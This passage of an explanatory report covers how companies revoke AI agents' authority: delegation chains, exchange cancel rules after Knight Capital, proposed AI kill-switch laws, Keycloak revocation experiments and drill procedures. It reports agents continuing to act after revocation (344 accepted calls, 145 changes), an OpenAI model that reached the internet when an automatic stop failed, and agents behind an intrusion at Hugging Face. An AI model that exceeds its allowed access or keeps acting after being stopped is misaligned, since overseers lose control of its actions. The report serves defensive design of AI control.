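A company can also revoke too little if it looks only at its own records. Suppose the repeat-order agent had passed part of its work to an agent at a logistics firm. A search of only the manufacturer's records would miss the logistics agent, even though its authority came from the purchasing agent. In the replayed tests, this kind of search missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed from one organisation to another.

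If the manager revokes the purchasing and maintenance agents together, the software must remove both agents' links before it works out which agents are still connected. If it assesses each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other parent still authorises the quote collector, which then keeps working with no valid parent. In tests on random networks, assessing the links separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches.

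The rule assumes that either parent's authority is enough alone. If company policy requires both parents to approve, losing one should stop the sub-agent. Zhu and Wang's protocol handles both kinds of policy and also deals with jobs already under way. The quote collector may finish a job for the purchasing agent only if the maintenance agent's current authority would cover the same job, and switching to that authority must not change or widen the job. Otherwise, a revoked agent's work could continue under another agent's name.

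Even a properly authorised agent may be acting on bad information. Zhan and colleagues tested a smart-home system in which an assistant read a corrupted schedule. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work, blocking the schedule at its source still left the assistant sending an average of 13 wrong commands to a lamp, as many as when nobody intervened. Airlock records which agent read what, so it could hold back the assistant and stop all 13 commands. A separate automation agent, which had not read the schedule, still carried out all ten of its own commands.

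Airlock needs a program on every machine and a central coordinator. Without Airlock's record of what each agent read, the duty manager can't tell whether the quote collector has read something harmful from the purchasing agent. If the manager suspects prompt injection, it is probably better to suspend the collector for an hour, even though the collector still has the maintenance agent's authorisation.

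### Effects already committed and services that give no answer

Gates and fences, like kill switches, can't undo an effect that has already happened. The supplier accepted the order for twelve bearings at 10:05, five minutes before anyone decided to revoke the agent, and may have shipped them by noon. Stopping the payment doesn't cancel the order, so the manufacturer may still owe the money.

Somebody has to contact the supplier from a different account to cancel or return the goods, because the agent no longer has access. The receipts in Zhu and Wang's protocol would help, since they list the unfinished and recent effects that each service accepted before its fence. Orders already complete when the root was retired may not be on that list, so the manager should also check the gateway's log.

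Zhu and Wang prove that if a supplier offers neither a fence nor a way to check for pending work, an outside observer can't reliably tell whether any work is pending, because a supplier with a delayed order waiting to run looks exactly the same as one without. The verdict has to remain "indeterminate" until the supplier provides better evidence.

The manufacturer can't install a fence in another company's systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says more generally that an organisation can no longer impose controls by itself once its agents work with those of other organisations. The manufacturer could require a fence and a status query in its contracts with large suppliers. For other suppliers, it can put the fence at its own payment system and hold the money until a person has spoken to the supplier.

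## Exchange rules for cancelling orders when a trader's system is down

The manufacturer has to persuade its bank and suppliers to install a fence that can refuse a revoked agent's work. By contrast, European Union law requires stock exchanges to be able to cancel a trading firm's waiting orders when the firm's own system can't. Trading programs pose much the same problem as the purchasing agent, because an order waiting at an exchange, like a payment in a queue, can take effect after the program that sent it has stopped.

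### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the markets. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight had installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still had old code that didn't register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

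Knight's staff could still reach the servers, but they had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They tried to repair the router while it was trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to malfunction too.

Knight lacked several controls that might have stopped the router sooner. It didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block further orders. Knight's main monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms, and staff had to memorize the limits because the screen didn't show them. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

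The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the agency's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. Unlike a faster kill switch, a spending limit connected to the router would have worked without anyone having to decide to use it.

### Three parties that can stop an order

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders, meaning orders that an exchange has accepted but not yet matched with a buyer or seller. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets them cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

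The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm does not need a single button for all this. The firm may use several switches and written procedures, as long as one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them. The duty manager's list of services could work the same way.

A firm can meet its own duty with a tool that fails when its trading platform fails. *Emergency Controls*, from the trading-software company CQG, describes a page the company built in response to the EU requirement. Users can cancel orders there by account, trader, algorithm and other categories, but they have to open the page from a menu inside CQG's software. If that software is down, or the user can't log in, the firm needs another way to cancel orders.

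The exchange provides one. Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue, such as an exchange, to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three circumstances:

- the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them itself
- the venue finds erroneous duplicate orders
- the venue or a regulator has suspended the member

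This path is fully out-of-band because the exchange uses its own network, logins and staff. The member must still be able to contact the exchange.

Cancelling waiting orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have sent more. The venue must therefore also be able to suspend a member's access, either on its own initiative or at the request of the member, a regulator or the clearing member, a firm that guarantees the member's trades. A company likewise needs to be able both to hold the purchasing agent's queued payments and to revoke its access, because an agent that still has access could queue more.

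Neither power reverses a completed trade. Article 18 requires venues to be able to cancel trades if their own trading systems malfunction, but a member whose program has bought the wrong shares will usually have to sell them.

Brokers provide a third way to stop orders. Some firms let clients send orders to an exchange under the firm's own trading code. The European Commission requires these firms to check each client's orders with controls separate from the client's. The firm must be able to stop a client's orders, and only the firm may change the limits. If a client passes its access on to clients of its own, the firm must be able to tell their orders apart, though it doesn't need to know who they are. A gateway could likewise give each sub-agent a separate number so that it can refuse one without stopping the others.

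### Cancel-on-disconnect

Asking an exchange to cancel orders takes time, and somebody has to notice the fault first. Cancel-on-disconnect automates the cancellation. The trader's system sends the exchange regular messages called heartbeats while it is connected. If the heartbeats stop for longer than a set time, the exchange treats the connection as lost and cancels the trader's open orders.

Under the European Commission's rules for trading venues, a member must test the function that cancels its orders when its system disconnects before it connects a new or substantially updated trading system. Each exchange decides how long to wait before cancelling. Suppose an exchange expects a heartbeat every 10 seconds and cancels after 30 seconds of silence. If a trader's system crashes just after sending a heartbeat, its orders stay in the market for another 30 seconds, and other traders can accept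 them at prices that may be out of date.

The exchange also has to decide which orders to cancel. A trader may have marked an order "good till cancelled", intending it to stay in place for days. Cancelling it after every dropped connection would defeat that purpose, but if the exchange leaves it in place, the trader needs another way to withdraw it during a long outage.

Under cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange withdraws orders it has already accepted, so the rule covers work that heartbeat credentials miss. The manufacturer could copy this by having its payment system hold the purchasing agent's payments whenever heartbeats from the factory's signing server stop. If the duty manager switched the heartbeats off at 10:10, the payment system would hold the 18:00 payment too.

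The table shows how the example exchange would respond to four faults.

| Fault | What cancel-on-disconnect does | What somebody still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The trader's system crashes | Cancels its waiting orders after 30 seconds | Manage the shares it already owns |
| The network fails for a minute | Cancels the same orders, although the system is healthy | Work out which orders have gone and replace them |
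| The system stays connected but sends wrong orders, as Knight's did | Nothing | Notice, then cancel the orders and suspend access |
| Staff are locked out while the system keeps trading | Nothing | Contact the exchange |

A short network fault can be expensive because the exchange cancels the trader's orders while the trader still holds the shares. Suppose a trader owns 10,000 shares bought at €50 each, with an order at the exchange to sell them if the price falls to €49. The order limits the loss to about €10,000. The network then fails for a minute, and the exchange cancels the order. If the price drops to €47 before the trader can replace the order, the loss is €30,000.

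A longer timeout would avoid cancelling orders during more of these faults, but it would also leave a crashed system's orders in the market for longer. The trader's software must also handle reconnection correctly. If it lists cancelled orders as still open, the trader has no hedge and doesn't know it. It may also send duplicates if it lists open orders as cancelled. The rules require members to test recovery after a lost connection, including resuming trading on the same day.

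The manufacturer can avoid most of this trade-off by holding payments instead of cancelling them. Share prices can move in seconds, so an order that an exchange held for an hour might then trade at a bad price. The amount owed for bearings doesn't change in an hour, so the payment system can hold the payment until somebody confirms that the agent is behaving properly.

### Cancelling by telephone

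When a firm's systems are down, its staff may have to phone the exchange. The EU rules don't prescribe how the exchange should check who is calling. Any check that relies on the firm's email or login system could fail in the outage that prompted the call. An exchange could instead keep a list of people each member has authorised, call them back on a number the member registered in advance, and ask for a code the member keeps on paper. The registered number should not belong to an office phone system that runs over the failed network.

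An impostor who got past these checks could remove a firm's hedges just before the market moved. But the caller can only cancel orders, not place them, which limits the harm much as the manufacturer's refusal-only key does. The exchange could reasonably require less proof to cancel orders than to restore access afterwards.

The regulations are more specific about keeping people reachable. The European Commission requires a trading firm to test its communication channels periodically, including its contact procedures outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time. Regulators and venues must be able to contact the firm's monitoring staff at all times. Venues must publish their policies on cancelling orders and suspending access, so a firm can learn the procedure beforehand and keep a printed copy.

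The manufacturer's bank could run a similar service, but the manufacturer would have to arrange it before an emergency. The duty manager needs to know which number to call, what proof the bank will require and how late it can stop a payment due at 18:00.

### Tests and what they missed

EU trading firms must assess their systems every year, including whether their kill functionality and other controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This test is sensible because a runaway program may flood the system that has to cancel its orders. Firms must also review and test their continuity plans every year. These plans must cover the loss of systems, staff, outside suppliers and data centres, and provide another way to manage outstanding orders.

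Neither regulation expressly requires a firm to shut off its own trading system and have an exchange cancel its orders. A firm could meet many of the annual requirements without learning whether the exchange would accept a cancellation request by phone. It could best test this outside trading hours, with a small order it can afford to lose.

Knight's case shows that a review can achieve little if it covers only the controls a company already has. The SEC found that Knight's first assessment under the American rule listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's staff disagreed about whether some later reviews were supposed to evaluate the controls or just confirm that they existed.

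Drills carry risks of their own. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with made-up data. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by fixing that one system and adding an item to a checklist. After a company practises revoking an agent, it should check that it has removed any test settings and that its gateways hold the right list of revoked agents.

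### Legal duties to stop an AI system

AI law covers stopping a system much less thoroughly than exchange rules do. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could restart.

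Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an agent that buys spare parts would probably fall outside the rule. The Act originally set the duty to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for some systems and August 2028 for others, so a company should check which date now applies to its own.

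That wording doesn't require the stop to work without the provider's platform. A button on the provider's website would appear to satisfy it, even if nobody could open the website during an outage. Perez adds that such provisions rarely specify who may stop the system, when, or what counts as a safe state. Halting the purchasing agent's program would not be safe if its payments still went out at 18:00.

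In the United States, a federal requirement that developers be able to stop their AI systems has only been proposed. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) notes that developers have no duty to maintain a working ability to intervene if a powerful model misbehaves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create that duty for systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

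Such a company would have to be able to stop running the model, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this through audits, system data or inspections. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

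Under the bill, an incident would qualify if unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It would also qualify, regardless of how much harm resulted, if a system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A few wrong bearings would fall far short of the first criterion but might meet the second. Incidents during structured testing don't count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

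This bill doesn't require an independent stop either. The government would order the company that runs the model to shut it down, and the company would do so with its own systems. If an outage or an intruder had disabled those systems, the order would have no effect until somebody regained control. The department could require an independent stop when it wrote the detailed rules, but the bill doesn't oblige it to. Like CrowdStrike's switch, a shutdown would also leave the purchasing agent's tokens and queued payments untouched.

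Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The Senate had blocked a similar proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

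Giella also reports an objection from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who would rather make monitoring mandatory. Gates argues that AI systems don't yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down. Even if he is right, that isn't a good reason to do without a stop, because Knight's router ran for 45 minutes without doing anything to prevent a shutdown. The Knight incident does support Gates's case for monitoring, since the firm's staff had a switch of sorts but didn't know when to use it.

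### One exchange and many services

Exchange rules are a useful model for AI regulators in two ways. They require that someone other than a program's operator be able to stop it, and that firms label their orders in advance so that a stop can apply to only some of them. Perez describes a case from June 2026 in which such labels were missing. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access didn't return until 1 July.

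The comparison is weaker when an agent works through many services. Every order on an exchange passes through that exchange, which can cancel it or lock the sender out. The purchasing agent may use a gateway, several suppliers, a bank and an email provider, and each can stop only the requests it receives.

Many trading firms use several exchanges, so they face a version of this problem too. Theirs is milder because every EU venue that allows algorithmic trading has the same duty to cancel orders, and a firm can read each venue's procedure in advance. Agents have no common rulebook, and after the Drift breach, services cut off the stolen tokens on their own initiative and on different days.

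Exchanges also know whom to call. They vet their members before admitting them, reassess them every year and can expel those that break the rules. A service that an agent contacts may not know who runs the agent. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. Hugging Face could defend itself, but it had nobody to ask whether the same agents were active elsewhere.

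The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bill before Congress, would begin to address this. Giella explains that it would direct NIST, the government's standards institute, to develop standards for identifying agents and their operators and for granting and revoking their access. With these standards, a service could match a revocation to the right agent, but it would still need a reason to act on it.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Of the proposals so far, this is the closest to the duty on exchanges. Banks and large ordering platforms could probably comply, since they already check customers and block payments, but a small bearings supplier would find it much harder.

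## The Keycloak experiments and how to test a revocation path

A legal duty to be able to stop an agent is useful only if someone can tell whether a stop worked. Software usually returns a success code after a revocation, but the code may confirm only that a message arrived. Liu and colleagues used Keycloak, an open-source identity server, to measure the gap between delivery and enforcement. In their main experiment, half of the gateways kept accepting revoked calls even though all the delivery records showed success.

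### Sending security events between systems

The experiments used an open standard that lets one system warn others about a security problem. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final specifications, including the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). The framework defines how systems send each other security events, and CAEP defines events about login sessions, including one for a revoked session. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page describes CAEP events as a way to reduce the access of "human or robotic users", so they can cover agents. Microsoft Entra's notices serve much the same purpose for the services that accept them.

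Each event is a message, usually signed, that goes from a sender to a receiver by push or poll. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, describes push, in which the sender contacts the receiver. The receiver checks that the event is genuine, is addressed to it, and comes from a source it accepts. It then stores the event and replies with code 202, "Accepted".

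The receiver is supposed to send the 202 immediately and do all other work later, so the reply normally arrives before any gateway has changed its behaviour. Once the receiver has replied, the sender might not send the event again. The receiver may also ignore the event, because security events "are not commands".

With poll delivery, the receiver requests new events from the sender and acknowledges them in a later request. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) advises receivers to acknowledge an event before acting on it, where possible, and the sender may then delete its copy. The sender may also delete events that go uncollected for too long. A receiver that reconnects after a long outage might therefore miss a revocation, so it should request the current status of every agent.

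A draft profile by Tulshibagwale and Deshpande (2024) requires senders to support both methods and to provide an address where receivers can request a test event. Requesting one is an easy way to check the connection between sender and receiver every day, but it doesn't test the connection from the receiver to its gateways.

### Global Token Revocation

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request to revoke all of a user's tokens. An outside party, such as a security tool or the company's identity provider, sends the request to the token issuer and names the user by email address or another identifier. The issuer must revoke the user's refresh tokens and require a new login. Revoking access tokens is optional, because an issuer may be unable to cancel a token that gateways check locally.

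An agent's software can log in again automatically, so somebody also has to disable its account.

The issuer replies with code 204 once it has accepted the request and started revoking. If the caller needs to know when revocation has finished, the issuer can send a CAEP "Session Revoked" event, but this is optional too. Liu and colleagues point out that this event concerns the issuer's tokens and a new login, and doesn't require confirmation from gateways.

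A company could give its duty manager a way to send this request without the platform's login, but the issuer would still have to be working. Parecki recommends that an identity provider sign the request with the key it already uses for logins. That would not help if the provider had failed or an intruder held the key. The draft allows other credentials, so the company could register a separate one in advance.

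Anyone who steals such a credential can log people out of everything. Parecki therefore advises letting each credential only revoke access, and only for the caller's own users. The draft never became a standard, and Parecki's last version expired in August 2026.

| Reply | What it proves | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Push, code 202 | The receiver has checked and stored the event | The receiver may never pass it to a gateway |
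| Poll acknowledgement | The receiver has collected and checked the event | The receiver may not have acted on it |
| Global Token Revocation, code 204 | The issuer has started revoking | Access tokens may still work |
| Optional completion notice | The issuer has revoked the user's tokens | A gateway that checks tokens locally may still accept one |
| Receipt from a gateway | The gateway has installed the refusal | Work accepted earlier may still take effect |

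### Six stages, from C0 to C5

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** the sender puts a signed event in a queue that survives a restart.
- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the event.
- **C3:** the receiver has verified and stored the event.
- **C4:** every gateway assigned to the receiver has installed the refusal and returned a receipt.
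- **C5:** no effect that the revocation should have prevented has happened during a stated period.

They define completion for a permission e and an observation period W as:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e), C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

G(e) is the set of gateways that might accept the permission. The formula leaves out C1 to C3 because those stages track the message, and a message can arrive without changing anything. Evidence for C5 has to come from the place where the effect would appear, such as a database, not from the gateway's own record of what it refused.

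A verdict of "complete" applies only to the gateways, calls and period that somebody listed beforehand. If the manufacturer forgot to list one gateway, the verdict would not cover it. If the observation period ended at 17:00, the revocation could count as complete even if the payment for the bearings went out at 18:00.

### Eight gateways and one blocked connection

The main experiment ran on 16 machines in one AWS Region. Eight were gateways, spread over three groups of data centres. The other eight were Keycloak, its database, receivers A and B, a file service, a database service, a machine that sent the test calls and a machine that caused the fault. Receiver A passed revocations to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B to gateways 5 to 8.

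Each round of the test, which Liu and colleagues call a block, included normal delivery, a fault and a recovery. Every phase followed the same steps:

1. Open a real session in Keycloak and then log out of it, which makes Keycloak push a signed "session revoked" event to both receivers.
2. Wait until the gateways have reached the expected state.
3. Send 225 calls through the eight gateways. Each accepted call creates one harmless file or one row in a database.
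4. Count the files and rows at the services themselves.

In the fault phase, a network rule on receiver B blocked only its connection to the gateways' control addresses. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and test calls could still reach every gateway and service. A broader failure might have stopped the test calls too, making it impossible to tell whether the revocation had worked.

| Phase | Receiver B's reply | Receipts from its four gateways | Calls that took effect in each block |
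|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 202, event stored | 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Connection blocked | 202, event stored | 0 | 112 of 225 |
| Recovery | Event still stored | 4 | 0 of 225 |

Liu and colleagues ran 30 blocks, then set up 16 machines again and ran another 30. Every faulted block produced the same 112 effects, 56 files and 56 database rows.

The number never varied because the layout determined it. Before the test began, the experimenters had assigned 113 of the calls to receiver A's gateways and 112 to receiver B's, so cutting off receiver B let through exactly those 112 calls, or 49.78%. If one gateway had been cut off instead of four, 28 calls would have got through. The experiment shows what this fault does but doesn't measure how often it happens in real companies, and the 60 blocks aren't 60 independent samples.

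In a second version of the experiment, run on one computer, Liu and colleagues replaced the refusal code in their own gateways with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for making access decisions. They cut off one of two copies after the receiver had stored the event, and again 112 of 225 calls took effect. The fault is therefore not limited to one gateway program, though they wrote the connecting software in both versions. They don't blame Keycloak, which correctly recorded that the receiver had accepted the event.

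Polling also worked in a smaller test, where a gateway accepted calls until its receiver polled Keycloak, then refused all 225 calls made after that. But polling can't recover an event that the receiver has already acknowledged by push, because Keycloak no longer holds it for delivery. A company that adds a second delivery route should trigger it whenever a gateway's receipt is missing, even if the first route reported success.

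### What a live agent did with the extra access

The 225 calls followed a script, so Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own next step. They ran an existing agent from MCPMark, a benchmark for models that use tools, on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent worked on ten tasks involving files or databases, twice with its access intact, twice with a normal revocation and twice with the fault.

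In each task, a program triggered the revocation after the agent's first tool call had finished but before the agent saw the result. The program logged out of the Keycloak session and waited until both receivers had verified the event. The agent then carried on and could retry, switch tools or give up.

| | Normal revocation | Revocation not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made more calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
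| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all accepted |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

Agents whose calls were refused made about two more calls each before stopping, while agents that still had access made about 19. A company can't rely on agents to stop that quickly, since another agent might keep trying for hours, but the gateway would refuse those calls too.

The total of 145 also depends on the tasks and the model. The agent completed only four of the 60 runs correctly, so many of the changes were probably mistakes. Newer models are much more capable and might finish sooner or make more changes. The zero is a firmer result because the gateway refused every call it received after the revocation took effect.

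### Why delivery records can't settle the question

Liu and colleagues prove that no monitoring program can certify a revocation from delivery records alone. The records can show that the issuer recorded the revocation, the sender queued the event, and the receiver acknowledged and stored it. Those records would be the same whether every gateway then refused the agent or one gateway never got the message and let a payment through.

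A program that has data from only the first four stages receives identical information in the two cases, so it has to report the same result for both. If it reports "complete", it is wrong about the second case, but if it reports "not complete", it can never confirm a revocation that worked. More detailed delivery logs don't help, because the cases differ only after delivery.

The program can collect evidence from the gateways and from the places where effects appear. Alternatively, the company can use heartbeat credentials, which expire even if no message reaches the gateway. Even with these credentials, the company can only find out whether the gateway is configured correctly by testing it.

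Liu and colleagues wrote a monitor to collect the evidence by joining the gateways' receipts with separate records of effects. Like Zhu and Wang's protocol, it can report that evidence is missing. A late receipt can't erase an effect that has already happened. In an audit of eight prepared cases, only one was a completed revocation. A rule that counted a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it gave seven false all-clears, and a rule that waited for gateway receipts gave five. The monitor gave none, though its developers wrote the cases.

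### Two predictions that failed

Liu and colleagues also report two unfavourable results. In the first, they modelled ten ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways while someone withheld messages from some gateways. Their preferred method pushed each revocation to the gateways and let them repair gaps from their neighbours and a shared log. In the alternative, gateways polled a log at intervals.

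| Gateways deprived of messages | Method | Revoked calls accepted per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Log polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Log polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |

Before running the model, they had set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway. Push with repair exceeded that limit when half the gateways were deprived of messages, so it failed their test, although it let through far fewer calls. The limit might matter to a provider with thousands of gateways. For the manufacturer, stopping an agent sooner would easily justify one or two extra messages.

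Heartbeat credentials also failed under the model, partly because they leave no positive record that anyone revoked the agent. An auditor could reasonably object to this, but a heartbeat can stop an agent without such a record.

The second prediction was that scheduling by risk would reduce harm and unauthorised effects by at least 30% compared with treating everything equally. On the benchmark tasks, it did slightly worse on both measures, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These results therefore don't support checking only a company's riskiest gateways.

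### A procedure for testing the second path

A company can model its own test on these experiments. The main change is to take the platform offline first, because a second revocation path that works while the platform is running may still depend on it. Facebook's drills, for example, had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone network.

The test should use a spare agent with the same kinds of credentials and sub-agents as the real one, so that a mistake doesn't stop production.

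1. List every verifier the agent can reach, including payment systems, and choose when the test will end. The end should fall after the next payment run.
2. Send harmless marked requests through every verifier and confirm that they take effect.
3. Block staff from using the platform's login, network and keys, but leave the agent running.
4. Note the time at which somebody decides to revoke the agent, then revoke it by the second path.
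5. Keep sending marked requests through every verifier, at fixed intervals and with a different number on each.
6. Look for the effects at their destination, such as the supplier's order list and the bank statement.
7. Record the last effect at each verifier. The slowest verifier sets the revocation window for the whole system.
8. Restore the platform and check that the agent stays revoked, then lift the revocation and check that the agent works.
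9. Revoke the healthy agent as if by mistake, and time how long it takes to get it working again.

The second step guards against a misleading success. If the marked requests never worked, their absence after the revocation is not evidence that the revocation worked.

A marked request should be harmless but real. The manufacturer could order a dummy part number that a supplier has agreed to record but never ship, and it could pay one cent from one of its own accounts to another. The gateway must handle these requests by its ordinary rules, because the result of a test sent by a special route won't apply to a real order.

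Testers can cut the duty manager off from the platform by adding firewall rules to the manager's laptop and suspending the manager's usual account for the day. They should also remove the platform's keys from the tools the manager uses. Leaving the agent's own connection open reproduces a lockout, in which the platform keeps renewing the agent's tokens. If a gateway queries the platform, testers should run a second test that also cuts the gateway's connection to the platform, to see whether the gateway fails open or closed.

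Testers can also reproduce the Keycloak fault deliberately by blocking the control connection to one gateway and then checking the manager's screen. If the screen shows the revocation as complete, the company has found a serious defect before an emergency exposes it.

### An example with times

Suppose the manufacturer has one payment system and an ordering gateway at each of two factories. Each factory also has a small server that checks two web hosts for signed revocations and passes them to the factory's gateway. On a Saturday, the manufacturer tests a command that suspends an agent and holds its payments.

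| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Send a marked order through each gateway every ten seconds, and queue a one-cent payment for 10:45 | The supplier's list shows every order |
| 10:08 | Block staff access to the platform | Orders continue |
| 10:10:00 | Someone decides to revoke the agent | The clock starts |
| 10:13:00 | The duty manager signs the command with the hardware key | Both web hosts have it within 20 seconds |
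| 10:13:40 | | The first factory's last order takes effect |
| 10:45 | The payment run begins | The bank statement shows no payment |
| 11:00 | The test ends | The second factory's gateway is still accepting orders |
| 13:10:00 | After a repair, someone decides to revoke the agent again | The clock restarts |
| 13:14:00 | | The last order takes effect, at the second factory |
| 14:00 | Restore access to the platform | Both gateways still refuse the agent |
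| 14:30 | Lift the suspension | Orders resume at 14:31 |
| 15:00 | Suspend the healthy agent without cause | Orders resume at 15:22, after two managers approve |

The first attempt failed. The first factory's gateway stopped the agent after three minutes and 40 seconds, but the company has to record the second factory's time of at least 50 minutes. A forgotten firewall rule had kept the command from reaching the second factory's gateway, although the server there had stored it. Anyone who checked only the server would have seen a successful delivery.

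After the repair, the last order took effect four minutes after the decision. Orders went out every ten seconds, so one sent just before 13:14:10 might also have got through. The company should therefore record four minutes and ten seconds. If the manager again took three minutes to fetch and use the key, faster servers could save only about a minute, but moving the safe closer to the manager's desk might save more.

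The false revocation stopped purchasing for 22 minutes. That figure helps the company decide how readily the duty manager should act on a suspicion. The testers should also check that a command signed with the wrong key has no effect and that the maintenance agent keeps working while the purchasing agent is suspended.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Published stopping times need the same care, because their measurements may start and end at different points. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this and says that model output also stops if that system goes down.

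The delay comes from a cache, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (凤凰网, 2026). Each time a job requests more model output, software checks whether the job still has permission, but it can reuse a saved answer for a short time. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. A gateway that caches an issuer's replies has the same kind of delay.

OpenAI counts the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, while 凤凰网 counts them from the moment the system receives the order. These starting points are nearly the same if a monitoring program both decides and sends the order, but they could be minutes apart if a person has to log in first.

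The figure also covers only the time until the model stops producing output. A script the model had already written, or a payment already in a queue, could take effect later. The figure isn't comparable with the manufacturer's four minutes and ten seconds, which runs to the last effect and includes a walk to the safe. The system covers OpenAI's research jobs, so it wouldn't stop a customer's purchasing agent.

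Automatic stops need testing as much as manual ones. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an automatic stop at OpenAI failed to trigger and a person later ended the run.

### Who can order a stop, and how often to practise

Before any emergency, the manufacturer should name a duty manager and a deputy for every shift, and state in writing that either may suspend an agent on suspicion alone, without first asking the team that runs it. The gateway owners and the bank need the list of names too. Otherwise a manager who has the key may still be delayed by a gateway owner who wants to call head office first.

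In the example, the manufacturer lost 22 minutes to a wrong suspension. Restarting a compromised agent could do far more harm, so two managers should approve an agent's return after someone has found the cause.

A security tool may also hold this authority. Parecki's draft includes such tools among the expected senders of revocations, and a program can act at night without waking anyone. The company should allow the tool only to suspend agents, and should notify the duty manager of each suspension. It should also cap how many agents the tool can suspend in an hour, so that a thief who took over the tool couldn't halt the whole factory at once.

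Liu and colleagues don't recommend how often to run a drill. The right interval depends on how quickly the revocation path can break without anyone noticing. In the manufacturer's example, a single firewall change was enough to break it. If such a fault is equally likely on any day, it goes undetected for an average of 45 days with a test every 90 days, or three to four days with a weekly test.

The company can test weekly if the test is automated. A program could suspend a spare agent every Sunday, send the marked requests, count the effects and raise an alarm if any verifier is slower than the last recorded time. It should also run after any change to a gateway, a key or the network. But an automated test needs a signing key that is always online, so it doesn't test the hardware key in the safe.

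People therefore have to practise as well, perhaps every three months. At least one drill a year should be at night and without warning, because the longest delay may come from a manager who doesn't hear the phone. The bank and the main suppliers will probably agree to no more than one drill a year. The deputy should run some drills while the manager is unreachable, using only the laptop, the key and the printed instructions.
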